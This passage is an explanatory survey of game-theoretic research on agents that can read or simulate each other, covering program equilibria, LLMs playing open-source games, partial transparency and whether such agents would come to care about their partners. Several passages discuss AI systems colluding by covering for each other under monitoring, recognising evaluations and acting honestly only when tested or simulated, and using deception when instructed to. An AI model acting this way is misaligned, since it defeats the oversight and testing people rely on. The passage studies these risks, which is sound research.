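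An equilibrium only has to survive one player switching at a time, whereas selection can also favour a small group of newcomers. Copy-matching programs can therefore use a secret handshake to spread among unconditional defectors. But selection does not remove every wasteful outcome, because copy-matchers that cooperate with their copies only half the time can still keep out rare newcomers, as the residents do in Herold and Kuzmics's model.

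Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria a population reaches, using a library of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD and the two unconditional types. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set. In all but one, either both players always cooperate or both always defect. In the exception, both players choose at random among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and receive an average payoff of 1.5. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least one-ninth.

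They then let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population they simulated from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DUPOC remained, but more often it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program called TitForTatBot, and all of them earned the same payoff.

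These results favour cooperation, but the researchers chose which programs could compete and didn't penalise them for the computing time they used. In practice, DUPOC would use resources searching for proofs. Once all the programs were cooperating, an unconditional cooperator would save those resources and could slowly replace DUPOC, much as Frank's cooperators stop checking their partners when honesty is common.

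### Three or more players

Copy-matching extends easily to larger groups, since each program can check all the others, but simulation is harder to extend. With three players, a program has to run both of its partners' programs to predict what they will do, and each of those may run two more. If each program skips simulation with probability *ε* = 0.1, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end.

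Simulating just one partner, chosen at random, would limit the number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Bea and Cal can each either give 3 units to all three players, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Al can do nothing, move 3 units from Bea to Cal, or move 3 units from Cal to Bea. If Bea and Cal both give and Al does nothing, everyone gets 6.

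Bea would get 11 if she took the 8 and nobody responded. If Al moved 3 of her units to Cal, she would still get 8, which is more than the 6 she gets if she doesn't take. To deter her, Cal must also stop giving, which leaves her with 5. Both Bea and Cal are then taking, Bea as the offender and Cal to punish her. If Al's program runs only Bea's and finds that she takes, Al can't tell whether she is offending or punishing, and so doesn't know whom to penalise.

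Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many layers of simulation there will be, so the process will stop. Each program can therefore run all the others one layer down and detect who took first. With this shared randomness, simulating programs can produce any payoffs that the players could reach independently and that give each of them more than her minmax payoff. These payoffs make up nearly all of Tennenholtz's range.

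Without shared randomness, simulating programs can still sustain cooperation between Al, Bea and Cal, because each player's action in their game changes payoffs by a fixed amount whatever the others do. But Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs cannot, in general, reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Oesterheld notes that the proof-based designs don't cover all games with many players either. Tennenholtz's design is therefore still the most general, although it is also the most fragile.

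### Language models as players

For a long time, nobody could write a program that made much practical use of an unfamiliar partner's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three played at random without using it.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless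 string. Models had more trouble with strategies that involved chance.

A reader that was 88% accurate on both cooperative and uncooperative programs would trust the cooperative ones about seven times as often as the others. For people judging strangers, the ratio was about one and a half. This comparison favours the models, because the strategies came from a public library and their programmers had no reason to disguise them.

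Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each copy saw the program its opponent had used in the previous round and wrote a new one. The two new programs then received each other's code and played ten turns of a game. Some copies were instructed only to maximize their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some could use deception where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

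The deceptive programs attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints often, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative programs lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

The programs' use of the code they received was highest in the first round and then fell sharply. The models still read their opponents' code between rounds, but they wrote programs that mostly responded to what the opponent did during play. From the second round on, another model acting as judge found that only 9.9% of the new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

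Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate selection between the three types, and the result depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that belong to the other player, the plain payoff maximizers always took over.

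It is hard to say how much transparency contributed to the cooperation in these games, because the players met repeatedly, and tit-for-tat works in repeated games even when players can't see each other's code. A single Prisoner's Dilemma would be a better test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not reach cooperative equilibria, so agents may not learn to cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

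Glass replaced code with ordinary English. Each strategy in his tournament is a short document that explains how to treat a partner, given the partner's document. One player has 60 units and can either split them equally or keep them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice that player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies was played against all nine, including itself, which made 81 decisions. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of them.

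| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators, except those who also share with takers | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Nobody | 40.43 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.86 and 56.30.

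When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the two agents' instructions. For DUPOC, Löb's theorem determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs. Here the outcome depended on the language model that applied the strategies, and the result was sharing. Glass points out that this result is a property of the model, not of the strategies. A model with a different tendency could have led two Mirrors to take.

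Glass also modelled a population in which higher scores strongly increased a strategy's share. About 80% of random starting mixes led to a population of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and one other conditional strategy, in which unconditional sharers had almost disappeared. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry and its allies protected unconditional sharers. Both populations cooperate, but they differ in whether they punish someone for being too generous.

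In this tournament, a player who shared gave up only about a fifth of what the recipient gained, compared with half in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because Glass counts each extra unit of money as worth less than the one before. The documents also couldn't mislead anyone about what a player would do, because the model took every decision directly from the text.

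## Agents that see only part of each other

Most agents know something about each other but lack full access to each other's code. A customer may be able to question an AI system without inspecting its internals, and two systems may know only that the same company built them. Whether cooperation survives in such cases depends on how often partners recognise a defector and how often they mistake a cooperator for one.

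In the model of Dekel and colleagues, cooperators recognise a defector with probability *p* and otherwise trust it. The defector's average payoff is 6 − 4*p*, so defection does worse than cooperation once *p* is above one-half.

This assumes that cooperators never mistake each other for defectors. Suppose they do so with probability *f*, which is the rate of false alarms. In the standard payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises her partner's by 4. A cooperator among cooperators therefore averages

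2 + 4(1 − *f*) − 2(1 − *f*) = 4 − 2*f*,

and defection stops paying only when *p* is above (1 + *f*)/2. If cooperators wrongly suspect each other 20% of the time, they must recognise 60% of defectors. Strangers in the laboratory trust roughly 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors, so *f* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.6, when it would have to exceed 0.7. At those rates a cooperator averages 3.2 and a defector 3.6. More suspicion catches more defectors but also causes more false alarms, so it helps only if trust in defectors falls by a larger proportion than trust in cooperators.

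### Programs that act on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues examined partial transparency with the same eight programs they had used for full transparency. Under full transparency, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC made up at least 15% of every final population. The rest were usually unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot, which predicts how its partner would treat an unconditional cooperator and then does the same. Of the three, only DUPOC could not be exploited by any other program in the library.

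Full transparency also lets one program single out another. In the library of ten programs, a few populations stayed near full defection. One of the programs added to that library defects against anything with DUPOC's exact code and cooperates with everyone else. Unconditional defectors gain from its cooperation but DUPOC doesn't, so DUPOC has trouble spreading when it is rare. After the researchers added two more programs, all the populations reached cooperation again. One of the two cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. It treats the original eight programs just as DUPOC does, but its code is different, so the hostile program cooperates with it.

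Under partial transparency, a program receives a belief instead of its partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs the partner could be. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. Suppose DUPOC's belief assigns 0.6 to another DUPOC, 0.25 to TitForTatBot and 0.15 to an unconditional defector. DUPOC would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.85, which is enough at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

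With no information, DUPOC assigns each of the eight programs a probability of one-eighth. It would cooperate with three of them, so it defects whenever its caution level is above 0.375. It can also now be exploited, because its actual partner may be a program it had assigned a low probability.

The beliefs concentrate on programs that resemble the partner. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways: by how often two programs act alike, and by how few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about a partner's identity that such a signal removes, from 0 to 1. At each caution level they looked for the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

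| Caution level | Threshold when signals reflect behaviour | Threshold when signals reflect code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With signals about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium also exists alongside mutual defection, and every simulated population reached the cooperative one. At that transparency, an agent is about as unsure of the other's program as if three programs were equally likely.

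More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty cooperate only at full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled endlessly between four programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

The figure of 0.48 is a share of uncertainty, while the one-half in the opening calculation is a chance of recognising a defector, so the two are not directly comparable. The payoffs in this experiment also differ: a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 0, and an exploited cooperator loses 1. With these payoffs, the opening calculation gives a threshold of one-third instead of one-half.

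The abruptness is probably due in large part to the rule the programs follow. A program's action flips as soon as its total reaches the caution level, and all eight programs in a run share the same level. A population with varied caution levels might change more gradually.

Duclaux and colleagues care about this result because cooperation between AI agents can harm the people who rely on them. If a company has one AI system check another's work, the two may do better by covering for each other. In this case, mutual cooperation in the model represents collusion, and a designer who wants to prevent it should limit what the systems can learn about each other.

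### Deviations that nobody can see

Information about a partner is useful only if it bears on what the partner will do. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise with the idea of an undetectable deviation, a change in what an agent will do that its partner cannot observe. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, anything it might learn about its partner, and any action, she could substitute a program that looks the same to the partner and takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations and each settles on a single program, the outcomes of the program game are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

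Suppose that two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate in equilibrium. One player replaces hers with a program that looks identical but defects. Her partner's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and she gets 6 instead of 4. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium, which leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome.

This holds no matter what else the players know about each other. They could know a program's author, its length and most of its code, and none of that would support cooperation if the hidden part could still reverse the program's action. This is the falsebeard problem again, and it applies to any trait that an agent can separate from its conduct.

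Testing a program doesn't necessarily show whether it will cooperate in real encounters. Suppose an inspector runs a program on 1,000 known cases and it cooperates in all of them. A program that cooperates only in those 1,000 cases would produce the same record. Adding another 1,000 cases doesn't help if the program's author knows which they are. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real encounters, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems able to recognise an evaluation raise this difficulty.

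Cooperation can also fail in ways the theorem doesn't cover. In the experiments, each of the eight programs produces a different signal at any transparency above zero, so no deviation is strictly undetectable. Cooperation still fails at a transparency of 0.47 because the signals aren't clear enough to change what cautious programs do.

### What the simulations leave open

Eight short programs are a very small sample of possible strategies, and nobody has shown that large neural networks have similar thresholds. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models, but they did not test any such models.

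Some of their results also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DUPOC's partner sometimes cooperates only because its own proof search, also limited to *k* characters, has failed. DUPOC then needs a proof of at most *k* characters that the partner's search fails.

A proof that a search has failed can't always be short enough. Suppose a program looks for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If there were always a short proof that a search had failed, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and its search would have found it.

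DUPOC's pairings with two of the simulating programs in the library of eight depend on whether such a proof fits within the limit. The main results assume that it doesn't. If it does, 959 of 1,000 populations reach full cooperation at full transparency, and the other 41 are still in full defection when the simulation ends.

The assumption matters more under partial transparency. If the proofs do fit, cautious programs can cooperate at some low levels of transparency, fail to cooperate at higher ones, and cooperate again near full transparency. They cooperate at high transparency whether or not the proofs fit, but the steady rise to a single threshold depends on the proofs not fitting.

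### Seeing only how similar a partner is

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent less detail than a belief about eight programs. Each agent sees a single number that measures how different the two agents are. The people who deploy the agents choose their policies. In the simplest case, a policy cooperates when the number is at or below a threshold.

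Suppose both agents have a threshold of 1, and each sees the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The gap is zero, so both always cooperate. If one owner lowers her agent's threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her partner's agent now cooperates 90% of the time, and her own 80%. She gains 2 units in the 20% of cases where her agent has stopped cooperating, and loses 4 units in the 10% of cases where her partner's has. With the standard payoffs, the gains and losses cancel, so she has no reason to change the threshold. If mutual cooperation were worth more, lowering it would leave her worse off.

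Bell-shaped noise makes cooperation harder. With this noise and the standard payoffs, equilibrium thresholds can't be higher than the most common value of the noise, so even identical agents fail to recognise each other at least half the time. Looser thresholds would avoid these failures, but each owner would then gain by tightening hers a little.

With a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can give the players any payoffs above their minmax levels, including very unequal ones. More natural measures rule out much of this inequality. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, rates copies as most similar and gives little information about agents that are very different. Then in symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the owner who was getting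 less could do better by submitting a copy of her partner's policy. Ann, whose program always cooperated while Bob's cooperated only 60% of the time, could have done this here.

Agents may still fail to learn to cooperate. The researchers trained small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating meant reproducing a complicated function. The networks took turns adapting to each other. In all 26 runs that began from random networks, they ended at or close to mutual defection. If one network ignores similarity, the other does best by defecting, so neither gains by starting to respond to similarity.

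In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with copies and defect against the rest. The networks quickly lost some of this initial cooperativeness as they adapted to each other, but 26 of the runs still ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The equilibrium can therefore sustain some cooperation, but training for individual payoff didn't reach it without this initial training.

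In these experiments, the number measured how differently the networks would act. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents could also cooperate if they learned that they had been trained in similar ways. But the theorem on undetectable deviations suggests that evidence about an agent's training can't protect its owner's partner if the owner can change what the agent does without changing that evidence.

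*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) treats similarity as the probability *b* that when a player changes her strategy, a similar partner makes the same change. The equilibria are the usual ones when *b* is 0, and exact copies, for whom *b* is 1, can cooperate. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects 2*b* + 6(1 − *b*), or 6 − 4*b*. If *b* is above one-half, she prefers to stay, because this is less than the 4 she gets from mutual cooperation. She would also leave mutual defection, because cooperating would earn her 4*b* on average, which is more than the 2 she gets by staying.

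This reasoning requires her to treat her own choice as evidence about her partner's. Someone who regards the partner's choice as already fixed will answer that defecting earns 2 more whatever the partner chose. Gauthier rejected that argument for transparent agents. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the agents' owners, whose choice of policy does affect what the other agent sees.

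### Paying to simulate a partner

Access can also be partial because it is expensive. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice can let a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has instructed it to steal, she loses everything and the company takes $150,000. For $7,000 she can run the system in an isolated test environment and learn exactly what it will do.

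If Alice always checked, the company would always be honest, and she could save $7,000 by not checking. In the equilibrium where they do business, the company instructs its system to steal 7% of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. She averages $16,250 whether she checks or trusts blindly, and the company averages $25,000 whether it is honest or steals. In another equilibrium, the company usually steals and Alice refuses to deal.

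Alice has to check just often enough to leave the company indifferent between honesty and theft, and that rate doesn't depend on the price of a check. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still check five times out of six, but the company would steal only 1% of the time. As in Frank's model, some cheating remains because checking is costly, and the amount falls as the cost does.

Simulation helps both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated, but it can hurt both when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people consider starting a business in which one of them would protect his profit with a password. If the other can simulate him, she can discover the password and take the money. He foresees this and declines to start the business.

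The company's AI system could also choose at random, in a way that no simulation can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar game in which Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. An honest robot earns Alice and Bob $20,000 each, and a dishonest one takes her money. Simulating the robot costs $2,000 and reveals only how likely it is to be honest.

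Bob can submit a robot that is honest only 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering that figure to about 83%, where trusting the robot earns her nothing on average. Simulating it would then cost her more than she could gain, so she doesn't. But if she never simulates the robot, Bob prefers one that always steals. In the only equilibrium, Alice walks away, just as she would if she couldn't simulate the robot at all.

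Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has a safer option that lowers the honest profit to $10,000 each and limits the theft to $25,000, and the robot can't tell which option she has chosen. She then prefers the safer option whenever the robot is honest less than about 88% of the time. Bob earns less from honest business under that option, so he has a reason to keep the robot honest at least that often. He will still sometimes submit a robot that always steals, but if checks are cheap enough, both of them profit on average. Unpredictability can also help protect secrets, because someone who learns only the odds can't read off a password that the robot picks at random.

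Simulation also requires Alice to have the right code. The company could give her a fake version, or change the system after she has tested it. A system that can tell a simulation from the real transaction can behave honestly when simulated and then steal in the real transaction, which is an undetectable deviation.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows how agents can benefit from not knowing whether they are in a simulation. Two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents may have watched a simulation too, and so on, with a fixed probability of each further layer. This setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so it can sustain cooperation in the same way. Suppose that agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on, and that any round has a probability *p* of being a simulation that other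 agents will watch. An agent that defects gets 6 if the round is real. If it is a simulation, the agents in the real encounter will defect in response, and each gets 2. Defecting therefore gives an average of 6 − 4*p*. Cooperating gives 4 with the standard payoffs, so cooperation holds when *p* is at least one-half, provided that the agents can't tell which round is real.

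## Whether readable agents would come to care about their partners

Agents that watch simulations of themselves can cooperate without wanting anything for each other, and so can programs that read source code. DUPOC searches for a proof and the copy-matching program compares two texts, but neither gives any weight to its partner's payoff. Here, an agent cares about its partner if the partner's payoff is part of what it wants. Such an agent will help in situations that no rule covers, and will help partners who can do nothing in return. A population of readable agents could cooperate fully without any of them caring about their partners.

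### Why readable agents may not need feelings

The argument against expecting readable agents to care about their partners starts from Frank's theory that people have to rely on signs of guilt because they cannot show each other how they will decide. Readable agents can show this, so they would not need those signs. Frank thought that guilt also helped people resist temptation, but an agent that gave future losses their proper weight would not need that help either.

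The next premise is that an agent able to show its decision procedure can win trust without any emotion. This holds for short programs, as long as the partner reads the same code that will run. Two DUPOCs get 4 each, and guilt would add nothing to that. The premise is weaker when the partner can't follow the code, or when the owner can change what the agent does without the partner noticing.

Selection among readable agents therefore need not produce concern for others, though it may. Selection acts on payoffs, so if a caring agent and a rule-following agent behave alike in every familiar encounter, they earn the same and selection favours neither. Which of them becomes common must then depend on something else, such as the resources needed to build and run each. They differ only when they meet something new. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators because its rule gives it no reason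 to spare a partner that can't retaliate, whereas an agent that cared about its partner would have a reason to spare it.

### Kindness as one solution among several

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a version of this argument in 2022. He was responding to the hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to value kindness for its own sake. Human evolution seems to support that hope, since psychopaths have not taken over, and people who really care about others do well partly because their care can be recognized.

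Soares replied that kindness was only one way to form alliances. It presumably helped our ancestors do so, but an agent could also build a long record of honesty, make its thinking legible, or merge with its allies. A related essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, calls niceness "not particularly canonical".

Minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can still differ in how much they adopt, how soon they lose patience, and which kinds of cheating they notice. The details of human kindness came from a particular history and kind of brain. Empathy, for example, may depend on people modelling others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. An AI that modelled people with different machinery from what it used to model itself could understand their pain without minding it.

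Soares also doubts that kindness would survive reflection. Suppose training makes an AI kind to people in front of its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to everyone or drop it. It might also decide that game theory is the right way to deal with others, and use it to secure the same deals without kindness. Small differences in how minds resolve such conflicts could leave them with very different values.

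Some respondents accept that kindness won't appear by default, but point out that developers can study how social instincts work in people and build something similar, instead of repeating human evolution and hoping that kindness emerges. The accidents of our ancestral past matter only through the brains they produced, which researchers can examine directly. This is a fair reply to pessimism about AI in general, but it addresses what a designer could build rather than what selection would produce. Nobody has yet built such an instinct and shown that it lasts.

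In response to the point about reflection, others argue that an agent that values kindness, and approves of valuing it, will avoid resolving its conflicts in ways it expects to destroy that value. On this view, the danger lies mainly in the period before the agent endorses its own kindness.

More optimistic critics note that the only highly intelligent species we know is kind to some degree, and that developers select AI systems for behaviour people like. Sceptics respond that a system can understand kindness without valuing it, and that human kindness often does not extend to outsiders.

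Selection by developers also differs from natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* discusses Zador and LeCun's 2019 argument that AIs will lack human-like drives for dominance and selfishness because AIs did not evolve by natural selection. Others think this is false reassurance. If Zador and LeCun are right, there is also one less reason to expect guilt and sympathy in AIs, since Frank attributes those emotions to natural selection too.

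### When a fixed action replaces a value

Soares and his critics argued without a model in which caring agents compete with agents that follow a rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse one, starting from Bester and Güth's game, in which each player picks a number and visible altruism or spite can draw a better response from the partner. Earlier models assumed that all players are responsive, meaning that they choose the best reply to their partner, given the weight *α* they put on the partner's payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues add fixed players, who commit to one action whatever their partner is like. Everyone can see a fixed player's action and a responsive player's *α*.

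In the workshop, where each partner's effort makes the other more productive (*κ* = 0.5), responsive players settle on an *α* of 1/3. Each then chooses 0.75*m* and earns 0.469*m*². A fixed player who always chooses 0.75*m*, without caring about anyone, earns the same amount with these altruists because they respond to him exactly as they respond to each other. Selection therefore doesn't favour either type.

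However, the fixed player is easier to exploit. An egoist earns 0.473 against someone who supplies 0.75*m* regardless, but only 0.465 against an altruist, who sees that the egoist will work less and so works less too. If enough fixed players drift into the population, egoists can then invade, much as defectors can once unconditional cooperators have drifted in among DUPOCs.

The population can also stay at the plain equilibrium, where everyone takes the action that two egoists would choose. In the workshop that is 0.667*m*, which earns each player 0.444. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium of a general class of symmetric two-player games, either everyone is committed to the egoists' action or everyone is responsive with an *α* that was already in equilibrium before fixed players arrived. Both kinds of equilibrium can be neutrally stable, meaning that no newcomer does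 better but some do equally well and may drift in. Neither is stable in the stronger sense of keeping all newcomers out. Selection can therefore still produce concern for others here, but that is no longer the only neutrally stable outcome.

### The cost of thinking

Unlike fixed players, responsive players have to work out a best reply to each partner. If that reasoning lowers fitness even slightly, it breaks the tie. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in a single game the only equilibrium is then the plain one, played by fixed players, and that it is stable in the stronger sense.

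Suppose the reasoning lowers a player's payoff by 0.001. An altruist in the workshop then gets 0.468, while a fixed player who copies the altruists' action still gets 0.469, so fixed players replace the altruists. After that, a fixed player who works a little less earns slightly more, and selection keeps lowering effort until everyone chooses 0.667*m* and earns 0.444. This is more than 0.02 below what the altruists earned, even after the 0.001 deduction for reasoning.

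A similar loss of payoff can stop a secret handshake from spreading. If recognising their own kind lowers mutants' payoffs by 0.01 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, they do worse than the defectors around them until they make up half a percent of the population.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that complexity also limits which customs punishment can protect. A population that punishes people for breaking a custom, and for failing to punish others, needs elaborate rules about what counts as a breach. If following the custom is only slightly better than being punished, a strategy that ignores the rules could spread because the advantage of being simpler outweighs the punishment. This would narrow Herold and Kuzmics's result that almost any way of treating one another can last.

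A conditional strategy can survive a complexity cost. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) models a population in which reciprocators, who follow conditional rules and punish defectors, can coexist with unconditional defectors. A small cost for following the rules lowers the reciprocators' stable share but does not eliminate them. If their share falls slightly below the stable level, they get higher payoffs than the defectors and recover. The altruists in the workshop have no such advantage over fixed players who copy them, so selection favours the fixed players if the altruists bear even a tiny cost.

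### Many games and one set of values

The comparison changes when agents play many games. A fixed player then has to learn a suitable action for each game and recognise when to use it, while a responsive player can apply the same attitude to partners in all of them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each different number in a strategy. A fixed player incurs it for every different action it uses, while a responsive player incurs it once, for *α*, plus a penalty for reasoning. With twenty games, a penalty of 0.001 per number and a reasoning penalty of 0.00001, a fixed player with twenty different actions loses 0.02 and a responsive player loses about 0.001. A single *α* won't be ideal for every game, but it may fit most of them well enough.

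They tested this in simulations with ten players and two games. In each of 30 rounds, a player usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. In one experiment, half the encounters were a game in which the players hardly affected each other. The other half were a game that ranged from strong rivalry (*κ* = −0.9) to strong mutual benefit (*κ* = 0.9). With a penalty of 0.001 per number, mutual benefit produced altruists and rivalry produced spiteful players, and stronger effects produced stronger preferences. When *κ* was between −0.1 and 0.1, players hardly cared about their partners. At −0.01, where the two games were nearly identical, they used one fixed action for both.

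Another experiment combined a rivalrous game (*κ* = −0.5) with a mutually beneficial one (*κ* = 0.5) and varied the penalty for extra numbers. With no penalty, most populations played each game's plain equilibrium. At intermediate penalties, populations switched back and forth between responsive egoists and fixed players whose actions were the best replies to those egoists. At a penalty of 0.0015, every population settled on responsive players with a single *α*.

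A single value can guide an agent in many situations, so the agent has less to store than if it kept a rule for each one, and the saving grows with the variety of situations. This is a reason to expect general values rather than case-by-case rules. It also suggests that readable agents may have a use for concern. Even when every commitment is visible, an agent that cares about its partners may need to store less than one that keeps a separate commitment for each occasion.

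General values can also be harmful. An equal mix of the rivalrous and beneficial games produced mild altruism. But when only about a tenth of encounters were a strongly rivalrous game (*κ* = −0.75) and the rest were a weakly beneficial one (*κ* = 0.05), the players became spiteful in both games. When nine encounters in ten had a *κ* of −0.5, shared preferences left the players' total payoff close to the lowest in the experiment.

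The result depends on costs that nobody has measured. The researchers adjusted the cost per number to roughly the smallest value at which responsive players almost always won, which was at least a hundred times the cost of reasoning. They admit that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops its ability to reason once, while it must learn each special rule separately and keep recognising when it applies. In absolute terms the cost is small, at 0.001, which is less than 1% of what each of two egoistic rivals earns when *κ* is −1.

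The model also assumes that players know each other's preferences. They might learn them through repeated dealings, but they would often have reason to mislead each other. The games all share one formula, so a single *α* can easily fit them. Wang and Wu find that when people choose their partners, no fixed mixture of concern for one's own payoff and for the total payoff is sure to prevail in every game.

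A more serious gap is that the altruists compete only with lists of fixed actions. DUPOC is a compact rule too, and it works in any Prisoner's Dilemma where it can read its partner. A selfish agent that drew up an enforceable agreement for each new situation might also need very few special rules. The simulations show that concern can beat a long list, but they don't test it against general conditional code, the main alternative in the argument about readable agents.

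DiGiovanni and colleagues think their model may apply to agents trained together by reinforcement learning. Rewards change an agent's behaviour somewhat as fitness changes a population, developers often penalise complexity, and neural networks seem to favour simple functions. Such agents might therefore develop altruism or spite if their training tasks resemble the games in the model. It is unclear whether large networks face anything like a penalty for each extra rule, since they have room to store many.

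### Guilt as a payment

In the earlier examples, guilt changed what a person wanted but did not itself reduce her fitness payoff. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled artificial agents whose guilt does reduce their payoff. The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An emotional agent counts its wrongdoings, and when the count reaches a threshold it punishes itself by giving up *γ* units of payoff. Unemotional agents never do this. The main results concern agents that punish themselves after every defection they regard as wrong. Some of them, the reformers, then switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting and punishing themselves.

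When agents felt guilty about every defection, whatever their partner had done, unemotional defectors took over at every value of *γ*. A reformer would lose payoff to guilt after its first defection, then cooperate for the remaining rounds with a partner that kept exploiting it.

In a second version, an agent felt guilty only if its partner had cooperated or had shown guilt for defecting. Reformers could then do well. With the standard payoffs and ten rounds, two reformers each get 2 − *γ* in the first round, where *γ* is the payoff lost to guilt, and 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 38 − *γ*. Two unemotional defectors get 20 each, so two reformers do better only if *γ* is less than 18.

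It also has to cost more than 2, which is what an agent gives up by cooperating. If *γ* is lower, an agent gains by defecting in every round and paying for it each time, as if guilt were a cheap licence to cheat. In general, reformers are more likely to replace both kinds of defector than the reverse when

*c* < *γ* < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*),

where *c* is what cooperating costs an agent, *b* is what its partner gains and Ω is the number of rounds.

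With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and ten rounds, the formula allows any *γ* between 1 and 9, but in simulations where all the types competed, reformers were the most common type only between about 1 and 1.5. When *b* was 4, that upper limit rose to about 5. Agents that felt guilty only after several defections could also succeed, but over a narrower range of *γ*, and they wasted more rounds before cooperating.

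This model ignores the effort of watching a partner for guilt. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) includes that effort as a deduction, *γ*ₛ, from an agent's payoff. Agents with social guilt incur this deduction and feel guilty only if their partner does too, while agents with non-social guilt avoid it and feel guilty whatever their partner feels.

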